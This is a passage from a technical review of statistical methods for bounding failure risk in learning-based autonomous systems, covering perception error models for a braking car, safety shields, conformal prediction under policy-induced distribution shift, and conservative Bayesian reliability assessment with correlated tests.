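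3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of distance, to all the data. If the curve changes by δ across a bin, extend that bin's interval by δ at both ends.
4. Combine the intervals with a model of the car's motion, which divides distances and speeds into cells. Depending on its exact position, a car in one cell can move to any of several others, and the model allows all of them. The result is an interval Markov decision process.
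5. Use PRISM to find the lowest probability of staying safe over all the permitted movements and all the detection rates in the intervals.

The third step is necessary because the confidence interval covers only the average detection rate in a bin, and the car may be at the far edge, where detection is less likely. The average lies between the lowest and highest rates in the bin, so if those two differ by at most δ, both are within δ of the average and the wider interval contains them.

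### Choosing the width of the bins

Narrowing the bins reduces how much the detection rate varies within each one, but it also leaves fewer images per bin, which widens the confidence intervals. The table shows both effects for the artificial detector, assuming 10,000 independent test images spread evenly over 50 metres and β = 0.05. It gives the distance from the estimated rate to either end of the interval, in percentage points, for a bin centred on 35 metres.

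| Bin width | Images in the bin | Due to limited data | Due to variation in the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| 1 m | 200 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
| 2 m | 400 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| 5 m | 1,000 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| 10 m | 2,000 | 2.9 | 24.5 | 27.4 |

Bins of about 2 metres give the tightest interval here. With more data, narrower bins would be better, although they make the model larger and slower to check.

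### Tests on the braking car

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler models of the detector. One used a single estimated rate per bin, another used confidence intervals without the widening step, and the third took its intervals directly from the fitted logistic curve. In every test the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second.

With the artificial detector, the full method's range of safety probabilities contained the true value at every bin width. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for very small bins. Single rates gave similar results with even narrower ranges. The logistic model was almost exact only because the artificial detector follows a logistic curve.

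The other study used YOLO11, a recent version of the YOLO detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images by driving the car towards a parked Toyota Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times and recorded 330 crashes, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 70 percent for the true crash probability.

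The full method's range again contained the true safety probability at every bin width, while the range from single rates never did. Intervals without widening worked only for small bins, and the logistic model failed for small bins. Cleaveland and colleagues conclude that the simpler models are not conservative and can overstate safety.

These results are good evidence that the widening step matters. But the system crashed in two thirds of the runs, so the study does not show how the method performs when failures are rare. The full method's bounds were also loose for wide bins. With the artificial detector, the bounds remained valid when Cleaveland and colleagues applied only 70 percent of the widening, but the proof requires the full amount.

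### Assumptions behind the intervals

The proof assumes that the logistic curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their studies and leave the theory for later work. Their CARLA results cast some doubt on the assumption, because the logistic curve that determines the widening described YOLO11 too poorly to serve as a detector model. The curve can only rise or fall steadily with distance, so if reflections hid the obstacle between 20 and 21 metres, it would miss the drop in detection. An analyst can look for such drops by comparing the detection rates in neighbouring narrow bins, and should increase δ if the rates differ by more than the curve predicts.

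The confidence intervals are also valid only if the images are independent. In the CARLA data, a 5-metre bin contains about 4,300 images, or roughly nine from each run. If the detection rate is near 50 percent and β = 0.05, the confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either way. If the nine images from a run were so similar that they counted as one, the interval would extend about 7 points either way.

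A further assumption is that misses are independent once the distance is known. In the example with four images, this gave a 19 percent chance of missing all of them. If the same conditions decided all four results, the chance could be as high as 50 percent, the miss rate at 35 metres. Wider intervals do not reliably cover such dependence, because lowering every detection rate by 13 percentage points raises the result only to 39 percent.

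The model can include some of this dependence. In their earlier braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues let the detection rate depend on the last three outputs as well as the distance. Each bin then needs eight rates instead of one, estimated from the same number of images.

The test images must represent the conditions of use. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* shows how much weather can matter, but both sets of CARLA runs used the same kind of obstacle and differed mainly in the car's speed. They therefore provide little evidence of how the bound would hold up for a pedestrian at night. The interval model in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes an explicit distribution over environments, which determines how perception errors arise. An interval estimated from one such distribution does not necessarily hold for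 another.

### Cutting the cost with monotonic safety

The analysis in step 5 can be slow because each cell may lead to several others. Cleaveland and colleagues' earlier shortcut speeds it up by keeping only the transitions to the closest or fastest cells. The shortcut assumes monotonic safety, meaning that moving closer to the obstacle or driving faster never makes the car safer. If this assumption holds, the smaller model has the same minimum safety probability as the full one. In their tests, checking the smaller model took about a tenth of the time.

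The simplification also helped when they sampled possible sequences of movements instead of checking them all. For a car starting 130 metres away at 18 metres per second, they sampled ten ways of choosing between the possible cells in the full model. The lowest safety probability they found was 96.2 percent, which took 603 seconds to calculate. A single sample from the simplified model gave 83.1 percent in 11 seconds. Sampling from the full model can easily miss the worst combination, so it tends to overstate safety.

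Monotonic safety can fail, as it did for the car that was safer starting 13 metres from the obstacle than 14. A water tank provides another example. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, so a level nearer the middle seems safer. It holds 100 units and loses 3 in each step. A faulty sensor reports that the tank is empty with probability 0.4, in which case the controller adds 40 units. Otherwise, the sensor reports that it is full, and the controller adds nothing. Over four steps, the results are as follows:

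- From 10 units, the tank runs dry if the controller never adds water (probability 0.13) and overflows if it does so at least three times (0.18). It stays safe with probability 0.69.
- From 40 units, the tank cannot run dry, but adding water twice is enough to make it overflow. It stays safe with probability only 0.48.

In a small model of a similar tank, the simplification raised the computed safety probability from 0.261 to 0.303. For the braking car, Cleaveland and colleagues suspect that the assumption fails near the thresholds where the controller changes its braking. An analyst could keep every transition near those thresholds and simplify the rest of the model, though the result would still be an estimate.

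### Correcting perception and restricting actions

Engineers can also use information about perception errors at run time. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard to TaxiNet that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82 percent of the test images. On these, the network's accuracy rose from 62 to 66 percent for distance and from 70 to 76 percent for heading.

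If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and the aircraft stops after ten rejections in a row. If the images are independent, the chance of ten rejections is about 3 in 100 million. If whatever spoils the first image also spoils the next nine, the chance is 18 percent. Stopping may be safe, but an aircraft that often stops on a taxiway is of little use.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method that changes each measurement before it reaches the controller. A neural network produces a set of states that could explain the measurement, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were the true one. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe, and the car took only 2.8 percent longer on average to complete them than it did with exact measurements. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set. The set contained the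 true state for 91.2 percent of the test data, but the safety proof requires this every time.

The proof also relies on a form of monotonic safety, which means that any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. In the paper's example, risk is the car's distance from the centre of its lane. But cars at opposite edges of a lane are equally risky by this measure and need to steer in opposite directions. If the set of possible states includes both edges, an action chosen for one could take the car off the road at the other.

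A shield removes actions that are too risky, without changing the measurement. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) first compute which actions are acceptable in each state. They then use conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

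The 95 percent is again an average. Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway, with 15 possible states. If all the states are equally common, the sets could contain the true state every time in 14 states and only 25 percent of the time in the other, and still average 95 percent. If that other state is at the edge of the taxiway, the shield is least reliable where the robot is closest to running off.

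Larger sets make failure less likely but leave fewer permitted actions. With 95 percent coverage, the shielded robot could complete its task more often than one whose shield assumed perfect perception. At 99 and 99.5 percent, it completed the task less often because it frequently had no permitted action left. An engineer who raises the coverage therefore also needs a safe way for the robot to stop or hand over control.

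Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability only for robots with perfect perception. The robot must also start in a safe state and always have a permitted action. Over n steps, the bound is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the highest risk the shield allows for an action. The bound for the robot in the corridor has the same form. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, the bound reaches 96 percent after 30 steps.

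Other shields use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot tracks the probability of being in each state. Scarbro and colleagues avoid this approach because it requires a model of how each state produces camera images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) combines POMDPs with interval probabilities.

Scarbro and colleagues leave the safety guarantee for imperfect perception to future work because their 95 percent coverage may not hold for a shielded robot. They collected the calibration images by placing the robot at random positions on the taxiway, but the shield influences where the robot goes, so a shielded robot visits a different mix of positions.

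## When the controller changes the data it was calibrated on

Any controller that sets its safety margin from recorded errors can have the same problem as the shielded robot on the taxiway. A new margin changes the controller's behaviour, which changes the errors, so the recorded data no longer describe the system in use.

### A safety radius from recorded errors

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a margin without assuming a shape for their distribution. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path and must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, summarise the usual method, which has four steps:

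1. Record N calibration runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Give each run a score, which is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time in the run.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted miss rate. If k is greater than N, q is infinite.
4. Plan a path that stays at least 0.8 + q metres from the predicted position at every step.

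A miss is a run in which the pedestrian strays more than q from the predicted path. The guarantee is

P( score of a new run ≤ q ) ≥ 1 − α

The bound requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only if it takes one of the top N + 1 − k places, which has probability at most α. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only its largest error.

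For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the engineers need at least 999 runs. With 999 runs, k is also 999, so the radius is the largest recorded score. With 998 runs, k is still 999 and the radius is infinite, so the car can't move anywhere near a pedestrian.

### What the guarantee averages over

The probability α is an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. If they use the largest of 999 scores, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999^999) that the true miss rate of their particular radius is above 1 in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 4,603 runs, the same number as a failure-free test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler formula for the confidence level 1 − β, which replaces α with

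α − √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence, this formula gives a finite radius only with more than 2.3 million runs. It is practical for the 10 percent miss rate in the paper's experiments, but not for rare failures.

Like the taxiway shield's coverage, the guarantee averages over situations, so the radius could fail for every child who runs into the road if that happens in only 1 of every 1,000 runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average guarantee suits the decision whether to deploy a policy across a population, but is less informative about a particular action in a particular context. An engineer who wants the same guarantee for runs where a child enters the road has to calibrate separately on at least 999 of them.

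### How a new margin changes the errors

Suppose the engineers collect their data with a car that passes pedestrians at 3 metres and obtain a radius of 0.5 metres. The planner now needs to stay only 1.3 metres from the predicted path, so it drives closer. Pedestrians who ignored a car 3 metres away may stop or jump aside when it passes at 1.3 metres. Their scores follow a different distribution, so the new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones.

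In an extreme case, a calibrated margin can turn a safe controller into one that always fails. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a system whose state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the engineer's model, x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. During calibration u is −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The 90 percent quantile of the model error is 1.34.

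A controller that uses the model with this margin tries to push x upwards by choosing u of at least 0.84. This pushes x down instead, and x falls below 0 within 1.2 time units on every run. The model error is now above 2.5 on every run, so the margin of 1.34 never covers it. An engineer would soon notice a model with the wrong sign, but a model that is inaccurate only for some actions can fail in the same way if the calibration runs rarely include those actions.

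### External shifts

A policy-induced shift is a change in the data caused by the controller itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls these shifts endogenous. An external shift happens whatever the controller does. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives changes in traffic density and road visibility as examples.

Engineers can deal with an external shift by collecting new data under the new conditions, as long as other road users don't react to the car. If they do react, the new data lead to a new radius and a new policy, and the change in policy causes a policy-induced shift as well. An engineer who recalibrates for winter traffic may need to recalibrate again for how that traffic responds to the winter controller.

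### Enlarging the radius for a bounded shift

If the engineers can limit the size of a shift, they can enlarge the radius to cover it. Suppose the shift changes the probability of any event by at most ρ, a limit on the total variation distance. Calibrating for a miss rate of α − ρ then keeps the real miss rate below α. With α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.0005, calibration takes at least 1,999 runs. If ρ is 0.001 or more, no finite radius is large enough.

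A different kind of limit applies if the shift can increase each score by at most M metres. Adding M to the radius is then sufficient. Rahaman and colleagues use a distance between distributions that allows both kinds of change, and they write the enlarged radius as

C + Δ(r)

where C is the ordinary conformal radius and Δ(r) is a correction for a shift of size r.

They keep r small by generating calibration data for the current conditions. Before deployment, they train a diffusion model (a neural network that produces synthetic data) to reproduce how prediction errors vary with an observable quantity such as traffic density. During operation, the system measures the density, generates matching data and computes a new radius. The correction then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic and the real data. In their simulations, a planner using fixed calibration data had more safety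 violations, and even synthetic data close to the real data needed the correction.

Generating more synthetic data does not reduce r, because all of it comes from the same imperfect model. If r is too small, the guarantee can fail badly. In the total variation example, the engineers calibrated for a miss rate of 0.0005. If the real shift is 0.01 rather than the assumed 0.0005, the miss rate can reach 0.0105, more than ten times the target. Traffic density may also leave out whatever changed people's behaviour, such as a crowd leaving a football match.

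### Limiting how far each update can move behaviour

For a policy-induced shift, the engineers control the cause. In their 2025 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the policy in small steps and add an allowance for each change:

new radius ≥ q + K · (largest change in the control input)

Here q comes from runs under the current policy, and K bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the car's control input. If the inequality holds, the new policy's miss rate is at most α with confidence 1 − β, and this bound is available before anyone has driven with the policy. The process starts from a radius large enough to be safe, then repeatedly collects data, computes q and updates the policy.

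The constant K can come from limits on how strongly each position affects the next:

K = (a · A + b) · (1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1))

The coefficients a, b and c limit how much the pedestrian's next position can change in response to changes in the car's position, the car's control input and the pedestrian's current position, respectively. The coefficient A limits how far the car's path can move per unit of change in its control input, and T is the number of steps.

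When c is greater than 1, K grows exponentially with the horizon. In one of the paper's simulations, a car moves near a pedestrian for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the pedestrian backs away at up to 1 metre per second. If the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives a K of about 190. Changing the car's planned speed by only 0.01 metres per second would add 1.9 metres to the radius.

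Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating K instead, by comparing paths under a grid of radii and taking the steepest change. This reduces confidence somewhat, because the estimate can be too low. Pedestrians deciding whether to cross are a difficult case, because someone may step out instead of waiting if a car is slightly slower, which moves their path by several metres. If the grid misses that change of decision, the estimated K is too small and the next policy may have no valid guarantee.

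They also provide a faster rule that combines K with the planner's own sensitivity to the radius. The product of these two constants is the gain g, which must be below 1. The next radius is

(q + g · r) / (1 + g) if q ≤ r
(q − g · r) / (1 − g) if q > r

where r is the current radius. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying among five others, the initial radius was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and g was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. If the engineers had assumed a gain of 0.3, they would have cut the radius to 2.85 metres. The radius eventually settled near 1 metre, although the convergence proof requires a gain below one third.

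In the car and pedestrian test, the method kept the miss rate within the permitted 10 percent while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the allowance, nearly every run was a miss in the early rounds. The predictor in this test was designed not to account for the pedestrian's reaction to the car, which made the shift especially damaging. But a miss is not necessarily a collision, and here the pedestrian was moving away from the car. In the quadcopter test, there were no collisions under any of the four methods compared.

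The confidence level applies to one update at a time. With 95 percent confidence in each of 20 updates, the union bound gives no confidence that all 20 policies were safe. If people are exposed to every intermediate policy, the engineers need to divide β among the updates, which requires more data for each.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, uses data from a safe policy to estimate the risk of a new one. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. The weight of each observation is the ratio

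probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the safe policy

Suppose a safe policy waits at a junction 90 percent of the time and goes the other 10 percent. In 10,000 independent runs, the car waits 9,000 times with no failures and goes 1,000 times with two failures. A candidate policy would go half the time, so each run in which the car went has a weight of 5, and each run in which it waited has a weight of 0.56. The weighted failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

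To allow for the next run, the method adds one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight, which raises the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the method moves the candidate back towards the safe policy by capping each probability at c times its safe value and then rescaling:

deployed policy ∝ min( candidate policy, c · safe policy )

It starts with a small c and increases it until the estimated risk reaches the limit. In this example, the car may go about 33 percent of the time.

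No sensitivity constant for pedestrians is necessary, because the engineers know how their own policy changed. The method does assume that the same action in the same context still has the same distribution of outcomes. The contexts must also keep the same distribution, so new weather or traffic can invalidate the result. A further term in the guarantee depends on how much c would change if one observation were replaced:

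expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s

Here B is the largest possible loss and s is the average relative change in c. With α = 0.001, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the bound is 1.1 percent, eleven times the target α. The risk could therefore be well above the target unless s is also very small.

The weights can also be too small. Prinster and colleagues found that the exact weights required too much computation, so they approximate them and take the largest weight from a sample of actions. If that sample lacks a rare action that the new policy strongly favours, the allowance for the next run is too low.

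Long drives make reweighting harder, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for its decisions. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely than the safe policy to make each of 100 decisions, the drive has a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few such drives dominate the estimate. Reweighting also can't be used to assess an action that the safe policy never takes, which rules out most changes to a deterministic controller.

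Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on selecting data for regression models and on designing sequences that imitate biological molecules. In the data-selection test, policy control kept the rate of constraint violations near a chosen limit of 20 percent. In the sequence test, more than 80 percent of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible, and moderate control slightly improved the final designs. These results support the method for tasks that tolerate frequent violations, but they provide little evidence about collision risks of 1 in 1,000.

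### Recalibrating until the policy settles

Binny and Dixit look for a radius that reproduces itself. They run the controller, compute a new radius from the resulting data and move part of the way towards it:

next radius = (1 − γ) · current radius + γ · newly computed radius

They repeat this until the radius barely changes. At an exact fixed point, the controller produces the same distribution of errors that its radius came from, so the conformal guarantee applies again. The intermediate policies have no such guarantee.

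The proof of convergence requires

L_MPC · L_CP < 1

where L_MPC limits how much a change in the radius shifts the distribution of trajectories, and L_CP limits how much that shift changes the next radius. If the product is 0.5 and there is no smoothing, a gap of 1 metre from the stable radius shrinks to about 6 centimetres in four rounds. If each round multiplies the gap by 1.2 instead, it grows to 2 metres.

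Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions and that L_MPC is finite if the planner responds smoothly to the radius. A finite constant can still be too large for convergence. These constants are not used to compute the radius, so the only sign that an engineer has underestimated them is that the radius fails to settle.

The table compares miss rates in simulation. In the 2026 maze test by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a robot with an inaccurate model of its own motion passes 17 round obstacles. They count a run as a miss if the model error exceeds the margin. Binny and Dixit count individual predictions instead, so the share of their runs with at least one miss could be much higher than the miss rate they report.

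| Test | Permitted misses | Calibrated once | Recalibrated repeatedly | Recalibrated with an allowance for policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | 10% | 33.2% | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | Not tested |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | Not tested |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so the direction of a policy-induced shift is hard to guess. A radius that is too large can also hurt performance. With two vehicles, it led to deadlocks and cut the success rate to 90.5 percent, compared with 96.5 percent after repeated recalibration.

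With three vehicles, repeated recalibration narrowly missed its target. Binny and Dixit stopped after four rounds, when the radius changed by less than their threshold, but it changed again in further rounds. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable. When they also retrained the predictor in every round, the miss rate fell to 7.1 percent.

The allowance for policy change had the opposite effect in the maze, where only 0.2 percent of runs were misses. All three methods in that test kept the robot safe on every run, so the experiment supports the error bound but doesn't show that the allowance prevented any collisions.

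### Why a long-run average does not protect one mission

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the radius during operation. They need neither exchangeable data nor a limit on the shift. A simple version treats the radius like the running score in SAFE-BOCP: with step size η, the radius grows by η · (1 − α) after a miss and shrinks by η · α after any other prediction. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

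observed miss rate = α + (final radius − initial radius) / (η · T)

If the radius stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the pedestrians do. But one mission may be too short for this to help. With α = 0.001, η = 0.1 metres and a radius that can grow by 2 metres, the formula allows 21 misses in 1,000 steps.

Even an exact long-run average miss rate puts no useful limit on mission risk. Suppose a car completes 1,000 missions of 1,000 steps each and misses 1 prediction in 1,000. The 1,000 misses could all occur in one mission or be spread out, one per mission. If a single miss can cause a collision, the mission risk in the second case could be as high as 100 percent. A controller could also meet the 1-in-1,000 average by using an infinite radius for 999 steps and a radius of zero for the next.

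Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because an average over time does not ensure safety at each point. These methods also adjust only after a miss, which may already have caused an accident. They still help keep predictions accurate as conditions change, but bounding mission risk requires another method.

### Certifying the finished controller

The engineers do not have to limit the policy-induced shift if they finish the controller before collecting new data with it. They fix the policy, the predictor and the radius, run the complete system, and count the runs in which a pedestrian leaves the radius. The Clopper–Pearson limit then bounds the miss rate, and 4,603 independent runs without a miss are again enough to bound it at 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence.

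Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state a similar certificate for a policy chosen before calibration. They object that fixing the policy in advance prevents engineers from using the calibrated margin to design it. That is a serious drawback during development, but engineers can still use any of the other methods to find a good controller and then certify it on separate data, without relying on K, L_MPC or the policy weights.

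If the controller fails the check, enlarging its radius creates a new controller that needs a new test. Dividing β among ten attempts raises the required number of miss-free runs from 4,603 to 6,905. The tests also expose people to a controller that has not yet passed. Updating the policy in cautious steps can reduce this danger, and counting misses lets the engineers detect a poor radius before it leads to a collision.

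The certificate still assumes that the test runs and later operation are exchangeable. Pedestrians may learn over several months that these cars always give way and start stepping out in front of them. A short test with a few cars would not include this change, even though the finished controller causes it.

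## What failure-free operation can show

Some safety systems act only when something goes wrong. A nuclear protection system, for example, shuts down the reactor when it detects a dangerous condition. Engineers describe such a system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on any one occasion when it is needed. At the Sizewell B power station in the UK, the target pfd was 1 in 1,000 for the main, software-based system and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired backup.

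The zero-failure formula requires about 46,000 tests without a failure for 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. At one test per minute, that takes 32 days. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is reasonable if demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings return to the same condition between them.

### From prior to posterior

Ninety-nine percent confidence means that a system that misses the target has at most a 1 percent chance of passing the test. It doesn't give the probability that a system that passes meets the target. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which one never fails and 999 only just miss the target. About ten of the 999 will pass along with the one that never fails, so roughly 90 percent of the systems that pass miss the target.

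A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the system meets the target. It starts from a prior, a distribution f(x) that describes how plausible each pfd x is before testing. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior confidence that the pfd is at most b:

P( pfd ≤ b | n successes ) = ∫₀ᵇ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx

The result can depend heavily on the prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three priors from the beta family, which is commonly used because it makes the integrals easy. All three have a mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, but they give 60, 63 and 83 percent confidence that the system meets a target of 1 in 10,000 before any testing. The 63 percent prior is equivalent to treating every pfd as equally plausible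 and then observing 9,999 successes. An assessor who chooses it for convenience therefore needs only about 36,000 failure-free tests to reach 99 percent confidence, because the prior already counts as about 10,000 more.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assessor who has to state a complete prior will probably add assumptions that no evidence supports. When tests produce few or no failures, those assumptions strongly affect the conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids them by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80 percent confidence in a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least posterior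 confidence.

Suppose design reviews justify 75 percent confidence that a system meets an engineering goal of ε = 1 in 100,000, and the required bound b is 1 in 10,000. The worst prior makes success as unlikely as possible for a good system and as likely as possible for a bad one. It therefore puts the 75 percent at exactly ε and the other 25 percent just above b. With θ for the prior confidence, the posterior confidence is

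θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ )

Confidence reaches 99 percent after about 38,800 tests. If the reviews justified only 10 percent confidence in the goal, reaching 99 percent would take about 75,500 tests, more than the zero-failure formula requires.

### Tests that depend on each other

All these counts assume the tests are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) list several reasons why failures can cluster. A failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause further failures. A sequence of similar inputs may stay for a while in the range the software handles badly. Conditions may also become steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

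They use the Klotz model, the two-state chain that described repeated missed detections. It has two parameters: x is the pfd, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The overall failure rate stays at x, so failures that follow failures, with probability xλ, and failures that follow successes must add up to x. The probability of a failure after a success is therefore

(1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

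A run of n successes needs one success to start with, followed by n − 1 tests in which no failure follows a success. Its probability, the likelihood of the test record, is

L = (1 − x) · ( 1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x) )^(n − 1)

If λ = x, the tests are independent and L is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures and successes both cluster. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so L is 1 − x for any number of tests.

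Consider a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, ten times worse than the target, and λ = 0.99. Its failures come in runs of 100 on average, so a new run starts only about once in 100,000 tests. The system passes all 46,000 tests with probability

0.999 × (1 − 0.00001001)^45,999 ≈ 0.63

If its failures were independent, the probability would be about 1 in 10^20. An assessor who could show that λ is at most 0.99 would need 4.6 million successes, a hundred times the usual number, for 99 percent confidence in the target.

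### Confidence that rises and then falls

Assessors don't know λ, and most would neither assert independence nor rule it out. Salako and Zhao let them assign a probability to each possibility. In the main example of their study of independent tests, the assessor assigns 5 percent to positive dependence (λ > x), 5 percent to negative dependence (λ < x) and 90 percent to independence. They then use the worst prior consistent with these probabilities and the assessor's beliefs about the pfd.

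For all three beta priors, this conservative confidence at first almost matches the confidence under independence. It then grows more slowly, reaches a maximum and falls towards zero as successes continue. Salako and Zhao prove that it eventually falls to zero for any continuous prior their theorem covers, if the probability of positive dependence is above zero. Negative dependence has no visible effect.

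The earlier example with 75 percent confidence in the engineering goal shows the same pattern. The table uses a 5 percent probability of positive dependence and leaves out negative dependence.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 5 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
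| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 0.07% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90 percent and never reaches 99 percent. The worst prior assigns the 5 percent probability to a system whose pfd is just above the target and whose tests all give the same result. That system passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999. A good system with independent failures and a pfd of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 1 million tests. A very long run of successes is therefore much more likely from the first system than from the second.

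### Is the worst case reasonable?

Perfect repetition is an extreme assumption, but some ordinary mistakes have the same effect. The test inputs may all be easy, or the program that checks the results may overlook failures. If a driving simulator never produces fog, a million simulated drives provide no more evidence about driving in fog than one drive does. Salako and Zhao argue that an assessor must use other evidence to rule out such explanations for the successes, because more successes of the same kind cannot.

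The model is less convincing for weather or temporary software faults, which eventually pass. If an assessor knows that λ is below 0.9, confidence in the example above eventually rises to certainty. At λ = 0.9, the bad system starts a new run of failures about as often as the good system fails. If λ is at most 0.5, reaching 99 percent confidence takes about 53,000 tests, even with the 5 percent doubt. Evidence about how long failures persist can therefore help more than further tests.

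Confidence also stops falling if the system might contain no faults, which is plausible for a simple protection system. If the assessor assigns prior probabilities of 70 percent to the system being fault-free and 5 percent to positive dependence, confidence rises towards 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or about 93 percent. Reaching 99 percent would require the prior probability of positive dependence to be below about 0.7 percent.

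A few failures can also help build confidence in a system. If its results repeated perfectly, it would pass every test or fail every test, so a mixed record rules out perfect repetition. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes required. Confidence does not grow this way if the prior evidence is too weak. For example, if the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor considers positive dependence at least as probable as meeting the engineering goal, conservative confidence is zero however long testing continues.

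Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the Klotz model treats all failures as equally serious and assumes the dependence between successive results stays the same throughout the system's life. It also conditions only on the previous result, so it cannot represent a problem that returns every winter. For a bad system with no observed failures, a more complex model could not make the worst case worse, because the probability of passing all n tests cannot exceed the probability of passing the first. But when λ is estimated from data, the model can be far too optimistic, as it was for the detector on foggy drives.

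### Predicting the next demands

The most cautious prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad divide the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into intervals and give each interval a prior probability, without specifying how that probability is spread inside it. Each way of spreading it defines a separate Bayesian problem. Assuming independent demands, their theorem identifies the problem that gives the lowest probability of failure-free operation.

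One example requires a 99 percent probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, this takes 4,602 successes. The conservative calculation keeps only that prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. It requires 46,861 successes. The worst prior that matches those three probabilities puts nearly all its probability at a pfd of about 2.4 in 10,000, which is low enough for some such systems to pass the tests but high enough to leave a meaningful risk of failure in the next 46 demands. A prior chosen to be conservative about the pfd's upper bound would put that probability elsewhere.

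If the system fails once, the uniform prior requires 9,229 tests in total, and the conservative calculation requires 52,320. Engineers would normally repair the fault and may want to start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. If the failure occurs on test 1,000, starting again with the uniform prior would end the campaign after 5,602 tests instead of 9,229.

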